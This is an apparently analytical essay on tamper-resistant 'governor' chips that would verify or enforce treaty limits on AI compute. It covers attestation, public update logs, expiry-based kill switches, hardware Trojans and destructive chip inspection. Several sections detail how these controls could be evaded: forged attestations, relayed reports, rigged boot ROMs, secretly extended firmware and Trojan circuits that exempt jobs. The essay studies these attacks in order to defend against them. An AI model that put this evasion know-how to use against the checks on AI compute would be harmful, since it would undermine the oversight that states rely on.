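AI chips on sale today already do much of this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes servers on which a remote customer checks two signed reports, one from the Intel processor and one from the Nvidia GPU. The GPU releases the keys for the protected session only after these checks succeed. But each report depends on keys that trace back to the manufacturer, so the arrangement is less suitable for a government that distrusts Intel and Nvidia than for a bank that trusts them. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of AI models, explicitly assumes that Nvidia's H100 hardware is trustworthy.

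### Firmware that reports on itself

The hash in an attestation comes from code that is already running on the device. If someone has rigged the boot ROM, it can load a version of the policy code that contains an exemption and record the hash of the approved version instead. The correct hash is public and only 32 bytes long, so the rigged ROM can store a copy, and every later check then passes.

Baker and colleagues point out this circularity and compare it to Thompson's corrupted compiler. They conclude that inspectors may have to open some chips and scan the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part that runs first. Attestation should still catch less sophisticated tampering, such as swapping the policy code without being able to alter the ROM.

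Their general approach is for the parties to disclose the design of every layer of a device, confirm that the device matches what they disclosed, test the design for flaws, and deal with any they find.

| Layer | Disclose | Authenticate | Test | Mitigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software above the firmware | Use open-source parts, or show the design confidentially | Secure boot and a secure compiler | Formal proof, attacks by expert teams, ordinary test cases | Patch it, or revoke keys |
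| Firmware | The same | Secure boot, plus scans of the memory that stores it | The same | Patch it, or treat it as a hardware flaw if nobody can |
| Hardware | The same, or use a designer and factory that the inspecting party trusts | Scans of randomly chosen chips, or oversight of the factory | The same | Stop using it, rely on other kinds of verification, or revoke keys |

The boot ROM falls between the last two rows because it is firmware that nobody can patch. Baker and colleagues mention that researchers have found an unpatchable flaw in Apple's boot ROM. The parties must therefore get every line of a governor's ROM right the first time, which is a good reason to put almost nothing there except the steps above.

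Baker and colleagues also warn that a published security component could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to anything that matters, in which case even a fully accurate attestation from it would be useless.

### Showing that the code stays in place

An attestation describes one moment. An operator could start a governor with the approved code, answer the other state's question, and then restart it with something else. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that firmware was there the whole time:

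- **Remove the option to turn secure boot off.** Many devices let their owners disable it, and a firmware update could take that choice away. Manufacturers have tried this before and left flaws that people exploited.
- **Count the time without it.** A hardware counter could go up by one in every clock cycle that the device runs without properly signed firmware. Inspectors would read it later. It has to be large enough not to return to zero. At 100 million cycles a second, a 32-bit counter would do so every 43 seconds, but a 64-bit counter would take more than 5,800 years.
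- **Ask at random times.** The governor would have to answer too quickly for anyone to reload the approved code first.
- **Measure from outside.** Electricity meters could confirm that a machine ran continuously and never restarted.

If random questions arrive once an hour on average and a cheat needs ten hours of computing, the chance that no question arrives during that time is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. But the questions need a live connection, which a military data centre may not have. The counter suits such a site better, although the inspecting party then has to trust another circuit.

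### Attacks on commercial attestation

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly forged the attestations of commercial processors. One group extracted the signing keys from fully updated Intel servers in 2025 and used them to run work on Nvidia GPUs outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

That attack needed physical access to the server, as did the one De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) disclosed in *DDRop* in September. They built a small, cheap device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and stops some writes from reaching the memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. On Intel's system, they could use it to forge attestation reports.

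Manufacturers generally don't promise to resist physical attacks, because their customers worry mostly about malicious software. These results therefore don't show that Intel or AMD failed at what they set out to do. But under a treaty, the inspected party owns the building and can spend months alone with the machine, so inspectors can't use the commercial systems as they are, and a governor's memory should be inside the sealed enclosure with it.

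Other attacks needed only software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's protected virtual machines that can also forge reports. AMD's security processor passed its own start-up checks even though an important memory protection had never been set up.

The attack by Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated a clever defence that governors might otherwise copy. AMD wanted to make sure that someone who broke into old firmware could not sign reports in the name of newer firmware. In simplified form, the chip holds a secret seed, and firmware version v receives

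H(H(…H(seed)…)), with H applied 255 − v times

and makes its signing key from the result. Version 10 receives the seed after 245 rounds of hashing and version 11 after 244. Version 11 can work out version 10's value by hashing once more, but version 10 can't go backwards. The defence therefore holds only as long as the seed stays secret. On the first generation of AMD server chips to use this scheme, Shen and Qin ran their own code through a flaw in the boot ROM's handling of old firmware, and from there they recovered the seed. They could then forge reports for any version, including versions that AMD had fixed.

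AMD had published nothing about how the chip protected the seed, so outsiders had to reverse-engineer it. An open design would have let reviewers look for the weakness before the chips went on sale.

An attestation can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can pass along a good server's attestation while connecting the customer to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Under a treaty, a state could have 10,000 compliant governors supply every attestation while other chips did forbidden work. Attestation alone can't rule this out, so the parties would also need a register of chips and some physical evidence that each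 governor controls the chip it reports on.

### A special version for one chip

Even if the boot ROM is trustworthy and the signatures are secure, the approving parties could sign two binaries, one for most chips and one for a few chosen chips. The second might contain a kill switch for a rival's largest data centre or an exemption for an ally's. It would pass secure boot because its signatures are valid.

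Petrie and Aarne note that it is hard to disprove a suspicion that a party has signed another update. Anyone can show that the party signed a particular update by producing the signature, but showing that it signed no others would probably take evidence from every device that holds its private key.

A public log makes that proof unnecessary. The parties add the hash of every released binary to a public list whose existing entries can't be changed, and a governor rejects any binary that isn't on the list. A secret version can't be used until its makers publish its hash, and then every other state can ask what it is for.

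The governor doesn't need a copy of the whole list. Take four releases with hashes a, b, c and d. The log's operator combines them in pairs and signs the result:

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To prove that c is in the log, the operator sends the governor d and H(a ‖ b). The governor computes H(c ‖ d), combines it with H(a ‖ b), and checks that the result matches the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 1,000 releases is ten hashes, or 320 bytes. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

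A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show the special version only to its target. To prevent this, each state can run a witness, a computer that signs a new root only after checking that the root extends the last one it signed. If governors accept only roots signed by both rivals' witnesses, the operator would need help from both states to keep a second log. This also gives each state another veto, because it could hold up every update by withholding its witness's signature.

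Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that have handled some AI requests from iPhones since 2024. It logs the hash of each software release, and a phone encrypts its request only to servers whose attestation matches a logged release. Apple also publishes the binaries so that researchers can examine them. This is close to what a governor would need. But Apple makes the phones, the servers and the software, so a rival state would want its own witnesses and builds.

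Public logs of the certificates that vouch for websites' identities have exposed misbehaviour. In September 2015 Google used them to find a certificate for google.com that it had never requested and might otherwise never have learned of. The security company Symantec had issued it, and said it was for internal testing.

A log shows that everyone received the same binary, but not that the binary is free of backdoors. The xz backdoor, for example, would have appeared in a log as an ordinary release. One binary can also treat chips differently, for example by reading the serial number and skipping the count on some chips. Such an exemption would be publicly logged with the rest of the code and might still go unnoticed. Settings need their own log entries because they can also make the same binary behave differently on different chips. A rigged boot ROM would bypass the log.

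### What an update does to a proof

The parties would have to formally verify each new version of the policy code before they log it, even if an update changes only one line.

The developers of seL4 recorded how much work it took to re-verify the kernel after changing it. They added a system call that combined several existing ones, which took a day to write and less than a week of one person's time to prove. Another change, to the way programs reply to messages, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions that the proof relied on throughout the kernel. The number of changed lines was therefore a poor predictor of the proof effort. A governor's designers could reduce later re-verification work by dividing the policy code into parts that assume little about each other.

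AI systems now do much of this work, as they have for Lean's verified checker. But if an update changes the specification, each state's experts still have to reread it and agree on what it means, and AI can't shorten that step. Machine checking also takes time. The proof of Parfait's certificate signer took 80 to 100 hours to check, so even a small fix to similar code could take most of a week to check before any official saw the result.

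### Urgent fixes

Security flaws make this schedule harder to keep. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of their attack on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May, 126 days later, although AMD needs no one else's approval to change its own firmware. Under a treaty, rival states would have to review the repair jointly, and telling the reviewers about the flaw would also show each government how to exploit it.

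The parties could speed this up by preparing some repairs in advance. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for a change to a settings file, within agreed limits, than for a change to the whole system. The policy code could include settings that turn off one type of message or limit how many requests it accepts in an hour. The original proof would cover every permitted combination of settings, so changing them in an emergency would need no new proof. This works only for flaws in features that the governor can run without for a few weeks, so a flaw in the signature check would still need new code.

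### The December 2026 cryptography statement

Signatures deserve special preparation. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently found mathematical flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased AI models. NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

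A governor built this year might still be in use in 2035, with factory-installed keys for the signature scheme its designers chose. If that scheme were broken, an attacker could forge the approving states' signatures and install any policy code. The states could send an update with a new scheme, but the old governors would check it with the broken scheme, so they would also accept an attacker's forged update.

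Protection against a broken signature scheme has to be in place from the start. Governors could require two signatures on every update, from schemes that rely on unrelated mathematics, such as ML-DSA and the hash-based LMS. If one scheme fails, the other still protects the update that replaces it. The boot ROM can't be updated, so it should contain a hash-based scheme, whose security depends on little more than the hash function that the rest of the system already needs. Each LMS key can sign only a limited number of times, but firmware needs few signatures.

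Old attestations would also lose their value, since anyone who could forge a signature could backdate a report. States could guard against this by logging the hash of each report when it arrives. A report whose hash was logged before the signature scheme failed would remain good evidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. That may well be responsible, but a Chinese official reading the statement would learn that the US government knows of weaknesses that China's may not. Under a treaty, one party could similarly know of weaknesses in the governors' own signatures that the other does not. Requiring two unrelated schemes also helps with this, because a state would need secret knowledge of both. The power to replace a scheme needs the same protection as the power to change the policy code, or someone could use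 it to install another Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Compulsory updates as an agreed kill switch

Operators may choose not to install a published fix. This matters less if governors only verify. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient then, because the attestation shows which version a chip is running and other states can draw their own conclusions. If governors enforce rules, an operator could avoid a new rule by never installing the update that adds it.

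Petrie and colleagues would therefore have each version expire. A governor might have to install an update every three months or block its chip. They describe a similar mechanism, a general operating licence, as "effectively a remote off-switch". They consider withholding permission the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, since an owner could intercept any message sent to stop the chip.

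Expiry is thus a kill switch that the parties have agreed to, and a rival can use it by not giving its approval. A proof of availability can't remove it, because the specification would guarantee service only while the firmware is current, and keeping it current depends on the states' approval.

Aarne and Petrie start from a design in which every approving state must sign each update, so each has a veto. If talks fail, every chip locks when the current version expires. They see a particular danger in a state that has secretly found a way around the governors on its own chips. It could refuse to sign, which would disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

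Their answer is to let some of the approving states extend the life of the current version. But a small group could abuse that power as well. It could agree to a strict new rule in public, secretly extend the old version, and go on using it in a hidden data centre. With three approving states, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed for an extension | States that can shut the chips down by refusing | States that can secretly keep the old version alive |
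|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three together | Any one |
| 2 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 | Any one | All three together |

If m of n states must sign, a shutdown takes n − m + 1 states and a secret extension takes m. These numbers add up to n + 1, so the parties can't make either action harder without making the other easier.

Another way to guard against a secret extension, which Aarne and Petrie suggest, is to keep each state's signing key inside a device like a governor. The device would number everything it signs and would not sign two versions for the same period. They leave the details to further research. A public log would also help if governors accepted only extensions recorded in it. The parties could then let a single state grant an extension, which would make a shutdown very difficult, and rely on the log to keep extensions public. But a single witness for the log must not be able to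 veto an extension by withholding its signature. One solution is to accept a log root once a majority of witnesses have signed it.

A longer grace period also weakens the switch. If versions lasted two years, no state could use expiry to win a month-long dispute. But a chip could then run for two years under a rule that everyone else had replaced, or with a flaw that everyone knew about. The parties could give security repairs a shorter deadline than rule changes, provided that reviewers confirmed that a repair changed no rule.

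Expiry also depends on a clock inside the governor. Someone who could move the clock forward could disable the chip early, and an owner who could stop the clock would never need another update. Petrie and Aarne mention counting processor cycles instead, but an owner could then save up permitted time by leaving chips idle.

The most direct protection is to limit what expiry can stop. Under a baseline ruleset, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights, chips can still do some work after their governor expires. The ruleset might permit any job on a small enough group of chips whose outside connections were too slow for the group to join a larger one. It might also permanently permit particular workloads, such as running a model that the parties had judged safe. A state could include the systems its hospitals rely on among those permitted workloads before it accepted the first governor.

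Such promises are hard to take back, and the full dangers of a model may become clear only years after the parties approve it. Petrie and Aarne add that if someone finds a flaw in the fallback version, the parties can't repair it without the users' cooperation. The governor should also store the list of permitted workloads as hashes rather than rely on signed permits, because anyone could add to a list of signed permits if the signature scheme failed.

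Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. Voluntary updates have nearly the same effect, because owners will install the ones that give them more freedom and ignore the rest. A ratchet would suit an agreement that began with very strict limits after a disaster, but not one whose rules were expected to tighten as AI improved.

Petrie and colleagues themselves doubt that early governors could enforce limits on future updates. Someone would have to define "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for permanent firmware to detect them, and get that firmware right at the first attempt. They conclude that the best way to keep backdoors and kill switches out of the chip is probably to use it for verification only, with no forced updates. That seems right for a first agreement between rivals, because a state that ignored an update would have to explain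 its outdated version number to the others, but its chips would keep running.

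## Hidden functions in the silicon

An attestation can show at most that a governor has loaded the approved policy code. Every proof about that code assumes that the governor's circuits execute it correctly. Suppose someone adds a small circuit that compares each incoming request number with a secret 128-bit value and, when the two match, makes the check against 4,096 return "yes". The governor could then approve a job on 40,000 chips, even though its code, hash and attestation are exactly what the parties agreed. Random testing is as unlikely to hit this trigger as it would be to hit one in the code.

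Processors also misexecute code by accident. According to *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), factory tests miss at least ten times as many defective chips as the industry's targets allow, for every type of computing chip in data centres. A wrong verdict from a governor could therefore come from an accidental defect rather than sabotage. Passing a factory test is also weak evidence that a chip hasn't been sabotaged, because the tests miss so many defects that nobody tried to hide.

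### How a Trojan gets into a chip

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Like a hidden function in code, it can disable the chip, leak data or exempt some jobs from the policy. It can also be tiny. In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a processor with a Trojan about the size of one logic gate, the basic circuit that combines bits. Each time a certain wire switched, a capacitor gained a little charge, and once it held enough, a program gained full control of the processor. In normal use, the charge leaked away before it reached that level.

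A hidden kill switch would not need unusual components either. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an openly agreed off-switch made of many licence-checking blocks on each chip, and notes that manufacturers could build these blocks from standard circuit components.

Engineers describe a chip in a language much like a programming language. Software translates the description into a netlist, which lists the gates and their connections, and then into a layout, a drawing of every shape on every layer. A mask shop makes stencils from the layout, a foundry prints the chips with them, and another company packages and tests the result. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, lists all of these firms, along with the suppliers of design software and ready-made circuit blocks, among the points where an attacker could compromise a chip.

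| Where the Trojan enters | Example | Is it in the layout? |
|---|---|---|
| Design team | An engineer adds a circuit to the description | Yes |
| Bought-in blocks | A supplier's closed memory block has a second function | Yes, but the buyer may have no readable version |
| Design software | A tool adds gates while producing the netlist | Yes, but not in the engineers' description |
| Mask shop or foundry | Someone edits the layout before printing | No |
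| Packaging | Someone puts a different chip in the package | No |

Comparing a finished chip with its layout can expose only the changes in the last two rows. Finding the others requires checking the design. Attackers in different rows might also cooperate, a problem that NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) examines.

### A correctness proof for Ibex

The strongest check on a design is a proof that it follows the processor's specification. In January 2026, lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* announced such a proof for Ibex, the small processor in OpenTitan. Ibex follows RISC-V, an open standard that defines what each instruction should do, with a machine-readable version in a language called Sail. The proof shows that, given equivalent inputs, Ibex's circuit description and the Sail specification produce the same memory operations in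 the same order, however long they run.

It works in three steps:

1. A compiler turns the Sail specification into a circuit that handles one event at a time, such as an instruction or an interrupt.
2. Engineers put this circuit beside Ibex and state about 900 properties that relate the two.
3. A model checker called rIC3 proves the properties in groups, and each group can rely on those already proved.

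Most of the properties need only a proof by induction over clock cycles, much like the proof of a loop invariant over a loop's iterations. The whole run takes less than 45 minutes on a good machine.

lowRISC previously needed a commercial model checker. The new version uses only free and open tools, so either state can repeat the proof. rIC3 can also produce certificates that a separate program checks.

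A Trojan in Ibex's description that reversed a comparison would eventually write the wrong verdict to memory, so the proof would fail. rIC3 could then return the inputs that trigger it. But the theorem covers the order of memory operations, not their timing, so a circuit that leaked a key by delaying some of them could pass. Knox and Parfait cover timing, but for much smaller programs.

lowRISC describes the proof's exceptions as relatively minor. They concern how the processor fetches instructions, behaviour that the specification leaves open, and the exact configuration of Ibex. A rival's engineers should start with that list, since researchers have already built Trojans that use only unspecified behaviour. The governor's designers would also have to use the configuration in the proof, or run the proof again on their own.

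Testing is a poor substitute for formal verification, even for finding accidental bugs. *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors* reports bugs in processors that had already passed verification and gone to manufacture, and several more in zero-riscy, from which Ibex descends. But *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025), which covers a version of Ibex with extra memory protection, cautions that no proof shows a deployed processor to be correct in an absolute sense. The proof applies to a description of the chip, and the physical chip that several companies make from that description may differ from it.

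### A leak in OpenTitan's memory controller

A governor contains much more than a processor core. One of the most sensitive parts is the one-time programmable memory, where the factory permanently stores keys and settings. On OpenTitan, this memory holds data for secure boot and attestation.

IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) describes how Andres Meza and colleagues checked the controller for this memory with information-flow tracking, which applies noninterference to wires. Engineers mark the secret bits in a simulated circuit. The tool marks every signal that a secret bit affects, and raises an alarm if a mark reaches a place where no secret should go. The researchers found a potential leak, traced its cause and proposed a repair, and the OpenTitan team issued a patch.

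Rizzo and Oberg write in *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust* that such analysis finds problems that conventional functional tests can miss. Oberg's company sells the tool, but the patch supports the claim.

The method has two limits that a saboteur could exploit. It tracks secrets only during the simulated runs, so it would probably miss a leak with a 128-bit trigger. It also needs a readable design. OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification* explains that the open controller wraps a proprietary memory block, which differs between manufacturers and handles debug access. An outsider can't track marked secrets once they enter that block.

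### Taking chips apart

Inspectors can open a chip and photograph it to find out whether the foundry printed the agreed layout. The best measurements come from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which used four chips and their layouts, each from a different generation of manufacturing. Generations are labelled in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer processes and finer features.

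The researchers couldn't alter existing chips, so one team secretly changed each chip's layout in ten random places instead. The other team ground and etched each chip from the back until it reached the layer of logic cells, the standard building blocks that contain the gates. It photographed that layer with a scanning electron microscope and used software to look for added circuits and replaced cells. An added circuit would have to take the place of the filler cells in the gaps between working cells, so the software looked for electrical contacts where only filler belonged. To find replaced cells, it compared each working cell with a reference picture of its type.

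| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area in square millimetres | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip. Dirt caused 161 of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on a 28-nanometre chip. The researchers expect a clean room and a better microscope to improve the results.

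Forty changes are a small sample, and today's AI chips have much finer features than any of these four. Still, the results suggest that designers could make the governor a separate chip and use an older process, such as 40 or 65 nanometres, on which this method found every change. They would give up some speed. A governor built into the AI chip has to use that chip's process.

AI chips are also large. Nvidia's H100 measures about 800 square millimetres, so at the rate for the 28-nanometre chip, a single microscope would need more than three years to photograph one, even ignoring its finer detail. Baker and colleagues suggest examining only a known security component, or dividing the work among many microscopes and several copies of the chip. The second option requires more equipment and destroys more chips.

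The comparison also covered only the layer of cells, so it wouldn't reveal altered wiring above them, and modern chips can have up to 100 layers. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described Trojans that change neither cells nor wiring. The researchers altered the dopants, the impurities that make parts of the silicon conduct, in a few transistors of a random number generator. Its output then had 32 unpredictable bits instead of 128, but it still passed its self-test. Other researchers later showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, but only with extra work.

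Even if a chip matches its layout perfectly, inspectors still need to check that the layout matches the published description. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. Inspectors can work backwards from the images, extracting the gates and connections, or they can run the design software again and see whether it produces the same layout, the hardware equivalent of a reproducible build. But design software often gives different results on each run, and running it for a modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues list matching the layout to the description among the problems that still need research.

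### Looking inside without destroying the chip

Silicon is transparent to infrared light. In 2023 the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang showed that an inexpensive infrared camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back while the chip is on its board. This does not damage the chip, so a state could photograph every governor it receives.

The wavelength of infrared light limits the detail to roughly a micrometre. On the 28-nanometre chip in the Bochum study, the average cell covers about two-thirds of a square micrometre, so a photograph wouldn't show a single replaced cell. It could show an added block of several thousand cells, or a different chip in the package. Infrared is therefore most useful for detecting swapped chips, which a spot check at the foundry can't catch. If a chip is under a metal lid, someone has to remove the lid first.

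*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* quotes a passage in which Puschner and colleagues call X-ray scanning more promising for the future than removing layers, because it might capture all the metal layers without damaging the chip.

Inspectors can also measure a chip's power use or radio emissions to look for the extra activity of a Trojan. *Design for Assurance* (2023) points out that details recovered from dismantled chips can make these measurements more accurate, so destroying a few chips could help inspectors check the rest. But ordinary variation between chips can easily hide a few dormant cells.

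### Laboratory tests of OpenTitan

Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, has tested real OpenTitan chips for a different weakness, vulnerability to attackers who have the chip in hand and very good equipment. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes attempts to extract keys by measuring the chip as it worked, and to make it skip or change steps by firing lasers at it. The testers also recorded the faint light that switching transistors give off, to locate the parts worth attacking. The targets included the Ibex core, the memory and the cryptographic circuits.

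The work led to several hardening measures for later versions of the chip, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's announcement that it had become an official testing partner. Neither account describes the weaknesses or gives the number of successful attacks. Outsiders can repeat some of the measurements because the project publishes its test suite.

An inspected party could mount these attacks on governors in its own data centre, so the inspecting party would want such an evaluation before relying on any governor. The inspected party would learn less from it, because the laboratory worked with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton to find out whether an outsider could break the chip, and didn't search for circuits that an insider might have added.

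### How many chips to destroy

A chip that inspectors have ground down can't go back into service, so they can examine only a sample. If a share p of all chips contains a Trojan and inspectors destroy n at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 299, this is 1 − 0.99^299, or 95%. It hardly matters whether the full stock is 100,000 chips or ten million. What matters is how rare the altered ones are. For a stock of a million:

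| Altered chips | Chance of finding one by destroying 299 | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | about 29,500 |
| 10 | 0.3% | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 950,000 |

For 299 governors like the 28-nanometre chip, the microscope work would take about 15 months on one machine, or six and a half weeks on ten. At 360 false alarms per chip, analysts would also have about 108,000 to check. They could start with alarms that recur at the same cell on different chips, because a saboteur's stencil prints the same change every time, while dust falls in different places.

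The table assumes that the microscope reveals every Trojan. If it revealed one only half the time, as with replaced cells at 28 nanometres, inspectors would need 598 chips instead of 299, provided the misses were random. But a saboteur who found a replacement cell that looked just like the original could use it on every chip, and then destroying more chips wouldn't help.

The draw also has to be random. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name chips by their unique identifiers, often at short notice, and that the data centre's operator then hand them over. Governors already in use contain secrets, so the operator would need to wipe them first, without a chance to swap them.

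### Why leaks are harder to catch than evasion

A state that wants to break a rule about large computations has to tamper with many governors. To pass off a job on 40,000 chips as one on 4,000, it might need to alter 36,000 governors so that they aren't counted. In a stock of a million, that is 3.6%, and a random sample of 299 would miss all of them only about once in 58,000 tries. A kill switch meant to halt a country's AI industry also has to be on a large share of the chips. For these purposes, destroying a few hundred chips is a strong check, provided that inspectors repeat it, because a state could tamper with its governors the day after they leave.

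A single governor may be enough for a leak, if it guards the right data. The inspected party fears this most and can destroy as many of its own chips as it likes, but the bottom row of the table shows that doing so achieves little.

The inspected party can also decide at random where each chip goes. Suppose its most secret data centre takes 10,000 of the million chips. A factory saboteur who alters one chip then has a 1% chance that it ends up there. To have a 99% chance of getting at least one altered chip into the data centre, the saboteur has to alter about 500. That is much more work, but a sample of 299 would still have only a 14% chance of finding one of the 500. The inspected party therefore still needs its own checks on every outgoing report, which work even when a governor is rigged.

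### Governors on reprogrammable chips

Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the governor's logic on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip built as a grid of small, nearly identical blocks. A configuration file, which the parties could publish and audit, sets what each block does and how it connects to the others. Images of the regular grid should also be easier to compare than images of an ordinary chip, because an extra circuit would interrupt the pattern.

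The greater advantage is that no one at the factory knows what any block will do. A Trojan can interfere with the comparison with 4,096 only if it is in the part of the chip that performs it, and the parties choose that part after manufacture. They could also give each governor a different arrangement of the same logic, which Petrie and Aarne expect would make many Trojans impractical.

This protects less well against a kill switch, because a circuit that stops the whole chip when a certain signal arrives works wherever the comparison is. Some parts of an FPGA also stay in the same place whatever the configuration, including the input pins and the circuit that loads the file, and a saboteur would choose those. The configuration file is one more binary to build reproducibly, prove correct and attest, usually with the FPGA maker's own software. FPGAs are also slower and larger than equivalent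 fixed circuits, which is a drawback for a governor that must keep up with an AI chip's traffic.

### Three governors that vote

Another of Petrie and Aarne's options is to buy governors from three manufacturers, give all three the same instructions, and act on the answer at least two of them give. Safety-critical systems use a similar arrangement to survive random faults. A saboteur would have to corrupt two governors to get a false verdict of either kind.

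The three answers have to be identical to the last bit for the vote to work, so signatures can't use a random number unless all three governors receive the same one. This requirement also makes it hard for a rigged governor to hide anything in the report, because the circuit that counts the votes blocks any answer that differs from the other two. Both sides still have to trust that circuit, but it can be simple enough for experts to check every transistor, like the 6502 in the warhead experiments.

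Petrie and Aarne note that using several manufacturers may increase the risk that a single compromised governor sabotages the chip. The vote doesn't control what a governor does electrically, so one of the three could overload a shared power supply or jam the wires it shares with the others. Any of three companies could now have planted such a function. Separate power supplies and one-way connections to the vote counter would reduce the danger. If one governor stops working, the other two have to agree on everything, so either of them can block a job.

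Voting also depends on the saboteurs not coordinating. Baker and colleagues propose comparing devices from different suppliers, but only to catch uncoordinated backdoors. Three manufacturers who bought the same memory block or used the same design software could all deliver the same Trojan. If an American company makes one governor and a Chinese company another, the third manufacturer has the deciding vote whenever those two disagree, so both governments would have a strong reason to infiltrate it.

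*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise has different trusted devices repeat the same computations, but each side needs to trust only its own. The gateway at the edge of a data centre also needs no processor that both sides must trust. A governor that reads an AI chip's data and reports to a rival can't avoid needing one so easily.

### Why the checks have to overlap

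Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the ways to verify a chip from design through manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues, who cite this conclusion as a reason for avoiding jointly trusted chips, specify that it applies to a highly capable adversary, and name three routes such an adversary could take. Each defeats a different check:

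- **A malicious bought-in block** is already in the layout, so a chip that contains it matches the layout perfectly.
- **Altered dopants** leave the cells and wiring unchanged, so ordinary images look right.
- **A swapped chip in the package** arrives after the foundry has finished, so watching the foundry doesn't help.

Nobody can patch any of them once the chip is in use.

Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. A governor would belong in that group. It is also one of the easier chips to check this strictly, because it can be small, open and made with a manufacturing process several generations behind the newest.

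They also propose neutral organisations to do the verifying, and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* asks why people who didn't take part in a chip inspection should trust the result, and that question applies to a neutral laboratory too. Two rival states could each examine half of the random sample in their own laboratories, with observers from the other side, and publish the images as the Bochum researchers did. Each could then run its own software on the other's images.

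The treaty would also have to settle in advance what happens when a laboratory finds a Trojan. If one governor in a sample of 299 is rigged, thousands more may be in service, and replacing them could take years. In the meantime, the parties would need to know whether those chips may keep running and which of their reports are still valid.
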